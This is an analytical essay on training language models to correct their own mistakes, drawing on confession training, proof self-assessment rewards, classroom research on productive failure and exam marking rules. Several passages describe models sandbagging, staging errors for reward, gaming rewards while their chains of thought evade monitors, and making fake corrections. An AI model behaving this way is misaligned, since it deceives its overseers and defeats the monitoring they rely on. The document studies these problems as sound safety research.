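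Staged errors are harder to detect through confessions. In a follow-up analysis, Barak and colleagues checked confessions on several tests of bad behaviour that differed from the training tasks. On most tests, training made the model more likely to admit that the behaviour had caused it to fail a requirement. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid the consequences of a high score. A confession about a staged error could likewise describe the false step accurately but omit that it was deliberate.

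Confessions also can't replace the chain of thought. Their fixed structure may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, and they report failures only after the fact. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession instead of the reasoning, it did worse in many tests, although confessions helped in some. Many of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions are not designed to report. But confessions work even for models that write no chain of thought, so they may remain useful as written reasoning becomes less complete.

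### Rewarding accurate self-assessment of proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a similar reward for mathematical proofs. When its researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the model to write each proof with a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

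R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The model's own score is s′, and m measures how well the self-assessment justifies that score. A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

If the self-assessment is always well justified when its score is right, the reward works out as follows:

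| Proof | Accurate self-assessment | Reward if the self-assessment earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 | 0 |

Admitting a failure always raises the reward, but never enough for a flawed proof to score higher than a rigorous one. A rigorous proof with a worthless self-assessment scores 0.76, while a slightly flawed proof with a perfect self-assessment scores 0.62. This is because the proof has more than twice the weight of the self-assessment. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the slightly flawed proof would score 0.7 and the rigorous one could score only 0.6.

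The factor m deals with a form of false candour, in which a verifier gives a flawed proof the right low score but invents the flaws. While training the verifier, the researchers realised this could happen, so they trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. A scheme that rewards S4 needs a similar check, because a model could be right to withdraw 70 and still give a false reason.

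The trained model could judge its own work well enough to choose between proofs. On problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist, the researchers ran 32 chains of revision per problem and picked the proof the model itself had scored highest. The verifier scored these proofs well above the average. When the model did not fully solve a problem, its assessment usually identified the real flaws. The experiments test the whole system, so they do not show how much of this ability came from the 0.24 weight on self-assessment.

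This reward covers only what is still wrong with the finished proof. A model that makes the double count in its reasoning, corrects it and submits a rigorous argument can earn the full 1.00, just as a model that never made the mistake can. It therefore has no reason to hide or stage corrections in its earlier reasoning. An overseer who wants to know about the 70 would still have to read that reasoning or ask for a report on it.

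### Grading only the final account

DeepSeekMath-V2's approach suggests a wider proposal, in which the model reasons in a private chain of thought that no scorer reads, then writes a final account of its solution for a reader. Process supervision applies only to this account. Scorers check each step of it, and perhaps also whether it accurately reports important changes of mind.

OpenAI already follows part of this approach. Since the experiments by Baker and colleagues, it has had a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. This policy is in tension with its original safety argument for process supervision, that step feedback favours reasoning people can approve of. The concern now is that a model may learn to write reasoning people approve of whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Step labels for mathematical correctness may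 do less harm because they are much narrower than a monitor for bad intentions, but they still directly reward how the reasoning looks to a scorer.

Yan and Hewitt showed that an ungraded chain of thought can also be uninformative. They trained three models with rewards that depended only on the output and deliberately contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned more for exceeding it. In another, the model had to score two equally good responses and earned more for favouring the one by Gemini. In the third, the model was told to write working code but was rewarded for code that passed only some of the tests. These models violated the task 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for control models trained with the proper rewards.

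A monitor that read the chains of thought flagged only 18% of the violations on average. On the word-limit task, models wrote outputs up to three times too long while reasoning mainly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the models' habit of discussing what the prompt asks for, even as training teaches them to do something else.

A bonus that lets a model gain reward by staging errors is also flawed, so the same problem could arise. The model might make more and more convenient errors while its reasoning still read like ordinary work on the problem. Yan and Hewitt's rewards were more extreme than a slightly oversized bonus, because they directly opposed the instructions. Still, their results mean that a developer can't assume that an ungraded chain of thought will expose staging.

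Their remedy is to describe the reward in the prompt. A language model compares attempts that received different rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The trainer keeps the description that most raises an untrained model's reward and adds it to the prompts during training. Models then wrote openly about the behaviour, in one case stating "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. For self-correction, a prompt could state how the scheme scores mistakes and retractions, so that a model exploiting the scoring is more likely to say so.

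Another option, proposed in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), is to add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much information it carries about the model's own output. The method needs no monitor and no labels, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing. However, this reward would not necessarily preserve retractions, because reasoning that goes straight to 60 may predict the answer 60 as well as reasoning that first states 70 and then corrects it.

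Leaving the reasoning ungraded is also difficult in practice. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* accepts that OpenAI's analysis rules out a huge, easily measured effect, but argues that an effect too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have done serious damage. Anthropic has made the same kind of error more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The article warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if developers start training them on chains of thought from the affected models.

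GRPO credits the whole response, so the reward affects the reasoning even when the scorer never reads it. If the account scores higher when it looks free of mistakes, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before such accounts, and a habit of tidying the account could spread to the reasoning. Rewarding accurate reports of corrections in the account would reduce that risk, because leaving corrections out would no longer raise the score.

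The proposal also gives up the more precise credit assignment that step scores provide during training. Judging by the results of Ma and colleagues and of He and colleagues, accuracy would probably fall only slightly, but the model could need many more training steps.

Developers can keep some of the benefit by using a PRM only to choose among finished solutions, since this does not change the model that writes them. But if they later trained the model on the chosen solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, a PRM that marks down S3 would push the model towards reasoning without visible mistakes, even though no one had added a penalty to the reward.

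## What does productive failure in mathematics classrooms show?

Productive failure is a teaching design in which students attempt a problem before being taught the method. The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed it and ran many of the early experiments in Singapore schools. Students who first tried and failed to work out a new concept often came to understand it better than students whose teacher explained it straight away. This looks like a reason to value a model's mistakes too, including S3, the false total of 70.

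### How the design works

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe two phases. In the first, students try to find several ways of solving a problem that calls for a concept they have not yet learned. In the second, the teacher compares their solutions with one another and with the standard method, which the students then learn and practise.

"Failure" here means only that students do not find the standard method. Their solutions may still contain sound ideas and correct arithmetic. S3, by contrast, is a false statement, and a model that then writes S4 can already correct it.

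The teacher gives no feedback on the solutions during the first phase, so the problem has to let students judge their own results. For example, a student who has never seen the double-count problem could start with the numbers from 1 to 10. Adding five multiples of 2 and two multiples of 5 gives 7, but listing the numbers (2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10) gives only 6. The student now knows that adding is wrong, and the teacher can later explain why.

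Teachers also tell students that they should expect some struggle and that any answer they can explain is a good one. Kapur and Roll recommend the design for three to five important concepts per semester, but not for practising procedures, where it has shown no advantage.

### An experiment on variance

Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, tested the design on the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean:

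standard deviation = √(sum of (each value − mean)² / number of values)

The students were 74 boys aged 14 and 15, in two classes at one school. The same teacher taught both classes for four 55-minute lessons. A test beforehand showed that none of the students knew the formula.

The problem-first class, with 39 students, spent two lessons working in groups of three on a single problem. A table listed the goals that three footballers had scored each year for 20 years, and the students had to invent a measure of consistency without help. The groups averaged about seven solutions, including graphs, counts of how often a player scored his average, and sums of the changes from year to year. No group found the standard deviation. In the other two lessons, the teacher compared the groups' solutions and then explained the formula.

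In the instruction-first class of 35 students, the teacher explained the formula at the start, worked through examples and pointed out common errors. The students then solved further problems in groups and did homework. They got more practice than the problem-first class, which had no homework.

Both classes then took the same test, with up to 10 points for each part:

| Part of the test | Problem first | Instruction first |
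|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard deviation | 8.70 | 8.69 |
| Comparing sets of data | 7.39 | 5.97 |
| Conceptual insight | 6.12 | 3.01 |

The gap in conceptual insight is about 1.4 standard deviations of the students' scores, which is very large for a teaching experiment. But the questions that tested conceptual insight asked students to evaluate flawed measures of spread. The problem-first class had spent two lessons inventing such measures and had then heard the teacher compare them, so the questions were closer to what that class had practised. Only one class used each method, so we also cannot separate the effect of the method from other differences between the classes.

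Kapur and Bielaczyc ran two more experiments to find out what produced the advantage. In one, with 54 students, one class invented solutions while the other studied and ranked seven solutions from earlier students, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. Both classes then received the same instruction. The class that invented solutions scored higher on conceptual insight (4.77 vs. 3.44) and on a question that applied the concept in a slightly new way (7.50 vs. 5.08).

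In the last experiment, with 57 students, the instruction-first class got better teaching. The teacher explained ten important features of the formula, such as why it measures distances from the mean and why those distances must be positive. The problem-first class still scored higher on conceptual insight, 4.44 to 3.55, but no other difference was statistically significant. That gap of 0.9 points compares with 3.1 in the first experiment. Different students took part, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but a good explanation seems to provide much of the benefit of the failed attempts.

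### The evidence across studies

A 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur in the *Review of Educational Research* pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies, with more than 12,000 participants according to Kapur and Roll. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

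Students who attempted problems before instruction did better on conceptual understanding and transfer (using a concept in a new situation), with g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). An average student in a problem-first group would score higher than about 64% of an instruction-first group. The groups did not differ meaningfully on procedures (g = −0.03).

Sinha and Kapur also checked how closely each study followed the productive failure design. Among studies that followed it closely, g ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. Larger effects were most clearly linked to evidence that students had produced several solutions, group work, instruction that built on the students' own solutions, and discussion rather than lecture in the second phase. For children in grades 2 to 5, the average effect slightly favoured instruction first (g = −0.09). Results for general skills, such as learning to change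 one variable at a time in an experiment, also favoured instruction first.

The link between following the design and larger effects is hard to interpret because the studies that followed it most closely also had the weakest controls. The 81 comparisons that changed only the order of problem solving and instruction had, on average, 32% of the design's features. The other 85 averaged 77%, but their two groups could also differ in other ways, such as teacher or style of instruction. A larger effect in those comparisons could come from the design or from these other differences.

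In *Problem solving before instruction (PS‐I) to promote learning and motivation*, a plan for a new review, González‐Cabañes, Garcia and colleagues (2023) similarly object that many of the studies did not give both groups equivalent materials. For example, some teachers discussed students' own solutions only with the problem-first group. González‐Cabañes and colleagues expect only the result from the more tightly controlled experiments, a g of 0.25, to be free of this problem. They also point out that Sinha and Kapur searched only among articles that cited the main papers on productive failure, and so could have missed relevant work from other traditions.

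Sinha and Kapur checked in two ways for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. They first looked for a shortage of small studies with small effects and found no clear sign of one. They then examined the spread of p-values among the statistically significant results, which suggested a real effect and gave an estimated size of 0.87. That estimate is probably too high, because the method ignores non-significant results and tends to overestimate the average when true effects differ between studies. The 0.25 from the controlled experiments is a more cautious estimate.

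Kapur has been involved in much of this research. A replication atlas run by the research network FORRT lists one replication of an early study, Kapur (2009), in *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, and Kapur also carried out that replication. Independent groups have tested related designs and found more mixed results.

### Why attempting first might help

Kapur (2015), in *Learning from productive failure*, argues that attempting a problem brings out what students already know about a concept from earlier lessons and everyday experience. Students who have tried several measures of consistency have some idea of what a good measure must do. When they later compare their solutions with the standard method, they can see why each part of the method is there. For example, a group that added up the yearly changes and found that rises cancelled falls has a reason to care that the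 standard deviation squares each distance from the mean.

Trying a problem first may also help students notice what they do not know. González‐Cabañes and colleagues cite several studies in which students who started with a problem reported greater awareness of gaps in their knowledge, and more curiosity or interest, than students who started with an explanation. But other studies found more frustration, lower motivation or less learning among students who started with a problem.

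### The case for teaching first

The main criticism comes from the psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory. According to this theory, people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. A student searching for an unknown method uses that capacity on guesses, many of them irrelevant, and has less left for learning. Sweller has therefore questioned what students gain from a slow search that may end without a solution.

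Kapur replies that much of the evidence behind this criticism comes from studies in which students had to discover a method with little or no guidance. Those studies show that discovery alone works poorly, but they do not test an attempt followed by instruction. He also argues that the limit on new information matters less when students can use what they already know, which would explain how groups with no knowledge of the standard deviation could produce seven solutions.

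In 2020, the critics Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and Sweller tested the order directly in two randomised experiments with middle-school science material. In the first, with 64 students, those who received instruction first did better on problems like those in the lesson, but the order made no difference to transfer. In the second, with 71 students and more complex material, those who received instruction first did better on both.

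They explain the results by element interactivity, which is how many interdependent parts of a problem a learner has to consider together. Counting multiples of 2 involves little of it, while correcting for an overlap between two lists involves more. Chen and Kalyuga (2020) likewise suggest in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first* that element interactivity may help determine which order works better. But in *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga compared the two orders at low and high element interactivity and found no difference in conceptual knowledge at either level.

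Other results also fall between the two positions. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) found in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* that students who received instruction first did better on procedures, and that merely delaying instruction did not improve conceptual understanding. Sinha and Kapur argue that disappointing results often come from studies that left out important parts of the design, such as building the instruction on students' solutions. This is plausible, but it makes the design harder to test. A strict experiment has to give both groups the same instruction, and an instruction-first group has no earlier attempts to build on.

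Research since 2022 has focused more on which learners benefit. In a science-teaching experiment, researchers who favor instruction first found that less knowledgeable students learned more when instruction came first, while more knowledgeable students learned more when they investigated first. Costley, Gorbunova and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 254 university students to start with instruction, with problems, or with problems and some support. Intrinsic load, the mental effort that comes from the material itself, did not differ between the three groups. So if starting with problems does harm, effort wasted while searching for a solution is the more likely cause.

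### Does the failure itself help?

Even if attempting problems first helps, the benefit may not come from making mistakes. In a study of 133 students, described both by Kapur and by Kapur and Roll, those who produced more solutions later did better on every part of the test. González‐Cabañes and colleagues note that this link does not depend on whether the solutions were right. This suggests that the variety of ideas matters more than the errors. But it is only a correlation, and *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure* also links learning to students' earlier achievement.

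Another way to test the role of failure is to give students hints during the first phase, so that they fail less. If failing is the useful part, hints should reduce learning. In a study of 109 seventh-grade students, Kapur found that unguided students learned more than guided ones. However, Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel found that hints improved students' solutions but made no significant difference to what they learned.

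*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) pooled 118 comparisons from 33 articles. Supported and unsupported attempts led to about the same amount of learning (g = −0.08, 95% CI −0.20 to 0.04). Problem solving did somewhat better than other ways of preparing for instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant (g = 0.22, 95% CI −0.06 to 0.51). So students can prepare well for a lesson without failing, or by failing less.

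The strongest evidence that failure itself helps students learn comes from *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich. In a classroom study and a laboratory study, prompts steered some students towards poor solutions and others towards better ones. The results suggest that steering students towards poor solutions may lead to better understanding and transfer. Both groups did better than students who had no prompts. The failure was deliberate, as in a staged error, but the researchers arranged it to prepare the students for a lesson, and the students had nothing to gain by producing a mistake and then fixing it.

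Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis cannot settle the question because very few of the studies reported how often students failed. They instead used evidence of several solutions as a stand-in, which they call a weak measure of failure.

Learners can also study other people's mistakes. In research on erroneous examples, students read a wrong or incomplete solution and try to find or explain its flaws. In a randomised experiment that Kapur describes, students learned most when they produced their own failed solutions, less when they evaluated other students' failed solutions, and least when they started with instruction. Loibl and Timo Leuders found that prompting students to explain errors during the later instruction improved their conceptual knowledge. The best order for right and wrong examples is less clear. As *The influence of the order and congruency* explains, productive failure implies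 that learners should start with little guidance and get the explanation later, which conflicts with theories that recommend more guidance for beginners.

The advantage of students' own solutions resembles a result from language models. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on planted errors often failed to recognise or correct the errors they made naturally. In both cases, learners seem to benefit more from practising on their own mistakes than on someone else's. But a trainer can have a model practise on its own mistakes without rewarding it for making them.

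### What would take the place of instruction?

The second phase is essential to productive failure. Kapur writes that students who only explore, without a teacher to bring their ideas together, are unlikely to learn much. For a model in training, several things might play the teacher's part:

- The reward for the final answer is the simplest candidate, but it shows only that 60 is right and 70 is wrong. It does not explain the double count.
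- S4 does explain the double count, but the model writes S4 itself. This makes it more like a student checking a result during the first phase than like a lesson.
- A person or a stronger model could read the attempt, say why adding 50 and 20 gives too many, and show the standard method. The trainer would then train the model on this explanation.

Only the last of these closely matches the classroom design. Ding and colleagues already did part of this when they prepared their model with examples that paired its own attempt with a larger model's solution. But the larger model wrote a new solution instead of explaining what was wrong with that attempt, and the experiments did not test whether the smaller model learned more because its own attempt came first.

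Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model on the same explanations of an unfamiliar kind of problem. Before each explanation, the first copy would be shown its own failed attempt, the second a different model's failed attempt, and the third nothing. The researchers would update all three on the explanations alone, then compare how often they solved new problems on the first try. If the first copy did best, the result would resemble Kapur's, and the training would not have rewarded any mistakes.

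There are reasons to expect a different result with language models. An attempt can change what a student remembers, notices and wants to know before the lesson begins. A language model's parameters stay the same while it writes, so a failed attempt can prepare it for an explanation only through the text left in its context. That text can hinder the model. Feng and colleagues found that removing abandoned branches made right answers more likely.

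### Credit, or only the absence of a penalty?

The classroom experiments scored students on tests taken after the instruction, which measured whether they could use and explain the concept. Students earned no marks for their earlier failed attempts. During the first phase, teachers encouraged students to explore and explain their ideas, including wrong ones, but they would have welcomed a right answer with a good explanation just as much. Examination marking is more relevant to whether a flawed solution deserves credit, because examiners do give marks for written working.

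A teacher's encouragement also has a different effect from reward in reinforcement learning. A teacher who praises a failed attempt wants the student to keep trying, and expects the lesson to make the error less common. A positive advantage for S3 in GRPO directly makes the model more likely to write S3 again in a similar context. The classroom design accepts early failure so that students make fewer mistakes later, and a bonus for S3 would work against that purpose.

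The closest equivalent to leaving a student's attempt ungraded is to leave the tokens of a model's attempt out of the training update, as Ding and colleagues did with first answers. A reward of 0 can still count against an attempt, because GRPO discourages any attempt that scores below its group's average.

The evidence that students learn more when mistakes carry no penalty is also indirect, because none of the experiments described here compared graded first attempts with ungraded ones. The nearest evidence comes from Sinha and Kapur, who recorded how much teachers made the first phase a safe place to try ideas, for example by saying that it was fine not to solve the problem. Effects were somewhat larger in studies where teachers did more of this, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some studies did not report it.

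Productive failure offers somewhat more support for valuing S4. In its second phase, students work out why an attempt falls short, and Loibl and Leuders found that explaining errors improved understanding. By analogy, a correction that identifies the double count may be more useful for learning than one that drops the 70 and starts again. However, the studies tested students' understanding after a lesson. They do not show that a learner should be rewarded more for a mistake and its explanation than for a right first attempt.

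Students with less prior knowledge did better when the explanation came first. Similarly, reducing the penalty on problems that a model finds hard, as He and colleagues do, may not help much if the model still has no way to learn the method it lacks.

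## How can a rubric credit real corrections but not rambling or staged ones?

Mathematics examiners routinely mark working that contains mistakes, and exam boards publish the rules examiners follow. These rules cover mistakes like S3, the false total of 70, and corrections like S4, which subtracts the ten double-counted numbers to reach 60. They also cover padding and students who give two answers in the hope that one is right.

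### Marks for method and accuracy

AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) is for an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. It gives method marks for a correct method that could lead to the right answer, and accuracy marks for results that follow from a correct method. Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance*, for the A level usually taken at 18, makes the same distinction. A student gets an accuracy mark only after earning the relevant method mark. Pearson (2024) explains in its guidance for teachers that some method marks also depend on other marks.

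Suppose an examiner sets the divisibility problem for three marks:

- a method mark for counting both lists (50 and 20)
- a method mark for allowing for the numbers on both lists
- an accuracy mark for 60

A solution that stops at 70 gets 1 mark, for counting the lists. The clean solution and the corrected one both get 3. In the corrected one, S4 earns the second method mark, S5 gives the right answer, and the examiner deducts nothing for S3. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), the marking instructions for a Scottish school exam, calls this positive marking. Students gain marks for the skills they show and lose none for errors.

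When a trainer adds up step scores without deductions, a model can gain by padding its solution. Examiners avoid this by giving each mark for a particular achievement, which a student can earn only once. An empty reflection after S5 earns nothing. S4 earns the same mark as the clean calculation 50 + 20 − 10, so a student gains nothing by making the mistake and then fixing it.

Pearson Edexcel has one stricter type of mark, "correct solution only", which requires that part of the question to contain no errors. If the mark for 60 were of this type, the student could lose it because of S3.

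Follow-through marks reward correct work that comes after a mistake. Suppose a second part of the question asks how many of the integers are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A student who still thinks 70 is right writes 100 − 70 = 30 and can get a follow-through mark, although 30 is wrong. Yang and colleagues would label that step wrong because it builds on the error. The scores differ because an examiner wants to know whether the student can subtract from a total, while someone using a PRM wants to know whether to trust the 30.

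Qualifications Scotland requires examiners to mark all the work after an error. In one four-mark question, a candidate combines two logarithms correctly but then writes that 2³ is 6. The candidate loses one mark for the error but still gets the last two for forming and solving the resulting quadratic equation. Later work earns marks only if it is about as difficult as the intended solution, so a candidate can't benefit from a mistake that makes the problem easier.

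The Scottish instructions even include an example in which the candidate corrects a mistake without comment. Solving a quadratic equation, the candidate writes x − 4x + 3 = 0, leaving out the square on the first x, then correctly factorises x² − 4x + 3 on the next line. The examiner gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt and awards full marks. A candidate who solves the miscopied equation and finds only x = 1 loses marks.

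A Pearson GCSE mark scheme, reposted by the revision site Exam Papers Practice (2025), awards 0 for a correct answer if the working clearly shows that it came from an incorrect method. AQA also penalises such answers, but gives the student the benefit of any doubt. A student who subtracts 10 from 70 for a reason unrelated to the overlap could therefore lose marks despite reaching 60.

ProcessBench's annotators found steps after an error hard to judge. Examiners face the same difficulty and reduce it by agreeing on rules for each question. At the exam board AQA, they study a sample of real student scripts before marking begins, discuss unexpected answers, and amend the draft mark scheme accordingly. A rubric for models would probably need similar revision, since models also use unexpected methods.

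### Crossed-out work and competing attempts

All these boards treat crossed-out work the same way. If the student has replaced it, the examiner marks only the replacement. Otherwise, the examiner marks the crossed-out work as usual if it is legible.

The boards differ when a student leaves several attempts without choosing between them:

- AQA has examiners mark each attempt. Valid methods can earn method marks, but a wrong answer or method costs marks.
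- Pearson Edexcel has A-level examiners mark the final and most complete attempt.
- Pearson's GCSE scheme has examiners mark the method that leads to the answer on the answer line. If the line is empty, they mark both methods and award the lower mark.
- Qualifications Scotland takes the lowest mark among attempts that use the same strategy, then the highest of those results across different strategies.

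In the Scottish example, a candidate makes two attempts at one strategy, worth 3 and 4 marks, and two at another, worth 1 and 5. Each strategy counts as the lower of its two marks, so the first counts as 3 and the second as 1. The candidate gets the higher of these, which is 3.

The table applies the rules to the three-mark question. In the last row, the student writes the full working for 70, then the full working for 60, and leaves the answer line empty.

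| What the student leaves on the page | AQA | Pearson A level | Pearson GCSE | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 crossed out and replaced by 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 crossed out and not replaced | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 crossed out and replaced by 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 and 60 both left, with no choice | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The 2 for AQA is based on the assumption that the student keeps both method marks and loses the accuracy mark. In its further mathematics certificate, AQA also does not let students combine marks from two alternative methods, so they cannot get full marks by adding up two half-finished attempts.

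Giving students the mark for their worst attempt discourages hedging. If examiners marked the best attempt instead, a student unsure whether the answer was 60 or 70 would always do at least as well by writing both. A rubric that credits the best passage in a model's long solution has the same weakness, because it rewards the model for producing more attempts.

S3 and S4 resemble crossed-out and replaced work, not competing attempts, because S4 explains why 70 is wrong and S5 gives one answer. Marking only the replacement has the same effect as scoring only the active derivation, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes. Examiners have an easier job, though, because a line through the 70 clearly retracts it, while a scorer reading a model's prose has to work out what the model has withdrawn.

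### Credit for correcting marked work

Some teachers let students win back part of the marks they lost by correcting their mistakes. *Improving performance in quantum mechanics with explicit incentives to correct mistakes* (Brown, Mason and Singh, 2016) studied this in a university course over four years. The same four problems appeared in the midterm and final exams. About half of the students could recover up to 50% of their lost marks by correcting their midterm answers. In the final exam, these students did significantly better on the repeated problems than the others, who had received the solutions but no incentive. Students who had done badly in the midterm benefited more.

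The problems were identical, so the study is better evidence that students remembered the corrections than that they could apply them to different problems. The students who corrected their work spent more effort on it and saw the solutions only afterwards, so the credit may not have caused all of the improvement.

The scheme gives students no reason to make mistakes on purpose because a corrected mistake always earns less than a right first answer, as the break-even condition requires. A student who gets 6 out of 10 and corrects everything ends with 8, while a student who was right the first time has 10. But the teacher has already shown the student where marks were lost, whereas a model that writes S4 has to find the mistake without help.

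### A rubric for reflection

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, wrote a rubric for a model's reflections and used it as a reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards, or RLERR. It has five principles, ranked so that the earlier ones are conditions for the later ones:

1. Truthfulness: the reflection judges the earlier step correctly.
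2. Constructiveness: it fixes the error or proposes a specific next step.
3. Specificity: it identifies where the error is or what is wrong with the logic.
4. Substantiveness: it does real checking, such as deriving a formula again.
5. Information gain: it breaks a loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

A strong language model, such as GPT-4o, reads the question and the whole solution. It looks for places where the reasoner checks or corrects itself, works out whether the earlier step was right, and gives the solution a single score from 0 to 10. The examples in the table are for the divisibility problem.

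| Score | What the reflection does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Rejects a right step or approves a wrong one | "Let me check. Yes, 70 is right." |
| 3–5 | Is vague or repetitive, or finds an error without fixing it | "Something is wrong with 70." |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it | S4 |
| 9–10 | Checks by another method or greatly simplifies the problem | Counting the 40 integers divisible by neither number |

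A reflection that fails on truthfulness cannot score above 2, however long or detailed it is. This sensibly guards against invented errors. The rubric also distinguishes a useful confirmation from an empty reflection, which a scheme that only counts changed answers cannot do.

The trainer feeds the judge's score into GRPO as a reward. Wang and colleagues say the full method combines this score with a reward for the right answer, but their formula includes only the judge's score. They do not explain how the two are weighted.

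The main weakness is that the rubric has no score for a solution that needs no reflection. The corrected solution should get 6 to 8, so if the judge gives the clean one less than 6, making and fixing a mistake scores higher than being right straight away. A model can get a 9 or 10 by solving the problem cleanly and then checking the answer by a second method. That is an honest way to get the highest score, but an easy problem may not need a second method. GRPO also applies the score to the whole solution, so a high score for S4 reinforces S3 too.

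Before using the rubric, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model to criticise its own solutions, keeping only critiques that ended in the right answer. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After critique training | After RLERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 47.2% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 58.5% | 61.7% | 65.1% |

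The table can't show how much the rubric contributed, because reinforcement learning on right answers alone might also have raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this only for the smaller model, on AIME 2024. Accuracy levelled off at 42% to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. But in the main results, the model trained with both rewards scored 44.2% on the same benchmark, so the peak probably overstates the benefit.

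They also report that the "effective reflection ratio", the share of reflection keywords that appear in solutions with right answers, rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the larger model. This ratio is a poor measure of whether reflection helps. If a model wrote "wait" five times in every solution and got 60% of its answers right, the ratio would be 0.60 even if the model never checked or changed anything after writing "wait".

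A separate test gives better evidence. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote first solutions to the 30 AIME 2024 problems and got 23.3% right. The larger DeepSeek model then criticised and revised them:

| Training of the critic | Accuracy after revision | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Critique training | 33.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
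| RLERR | 50.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

After RLERR, the critic corrected nine wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. Some of those nine corrections may be fresh solutions, since the critic could solve 63.1% of these problems on its own and could have reached the right answer without finding the first model's error.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training may make a model too cautious, so that it sometimes "corrects" valid steps. The cap of 2 should discourage this, but only if the judge identifies those steps as valid. The judging prompt does not include the right answer, so the judge has to check competition mathematics by itself. Yang and colleagues had people review the step judgements of three models, and GPT-4o's were the least reliable. If the judge mistakenly marks a valid step as wrong, the needless correction could score 6 or more.

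The mix of training critiques could also affect this risk, because a model trained only on corrections has no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding 500 critiques that confirmed right solutions to 1,000 that corrected wrong ones gave the best average accuracy, 61.7%, compared with 60.8% for adding none. The difference is small, and adding more than 500 did not help.

### True, fake and refused corrections

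A model can acknowledge an error without fixing it. After S3, it might write: "Some numbers may be counted twice, so let me correct that. The total is 70, so 30 are divisible by neither." A scorer that looks for admissions of error would accept this passage, even though the model still subtracts the uncorrected total of 70 from 100.

Jiang and colleagues, whose comparison of first and later solutions in a chain of thought appeared earlier, measured how often this happens. They used Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics and science tasks and chose errors from the first fifth of the reasoning. They then inserted a prompt telling the model that it had made an error, and sorted its response into one of three types:

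- True correction: the model identifies the error and fixes it.
- Fake correction: the model edits the text but continues to reason from the original mistake.
- Refusal: the model denies the error or leaves it in place.

| Where the model received the prompt | True | Fake | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

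By the last solution, nearly all the responses were fake corrections. Even in first solutions, where the model did best, about a third of its apparent corrections did not fix the error. The model had help finding these errors, so the figures do not measure how often its unprompted corrections are fake.

Jiang and colleagues do not explain who or what sorted the responses, or how reliable the sorting was. They did check another set of labels, for which a language model judged which earlier error caused a later one. On 500 pairs of errors, the model agreed with the combined judgement of four experts 94% of the time. Without a similar check for corrections, the precise percentages are uncertain, although the difference between first and later solutions is large. Part of that difference may arise because an error from the start of the reasoning is much further back by the time the model writes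 a later solution.

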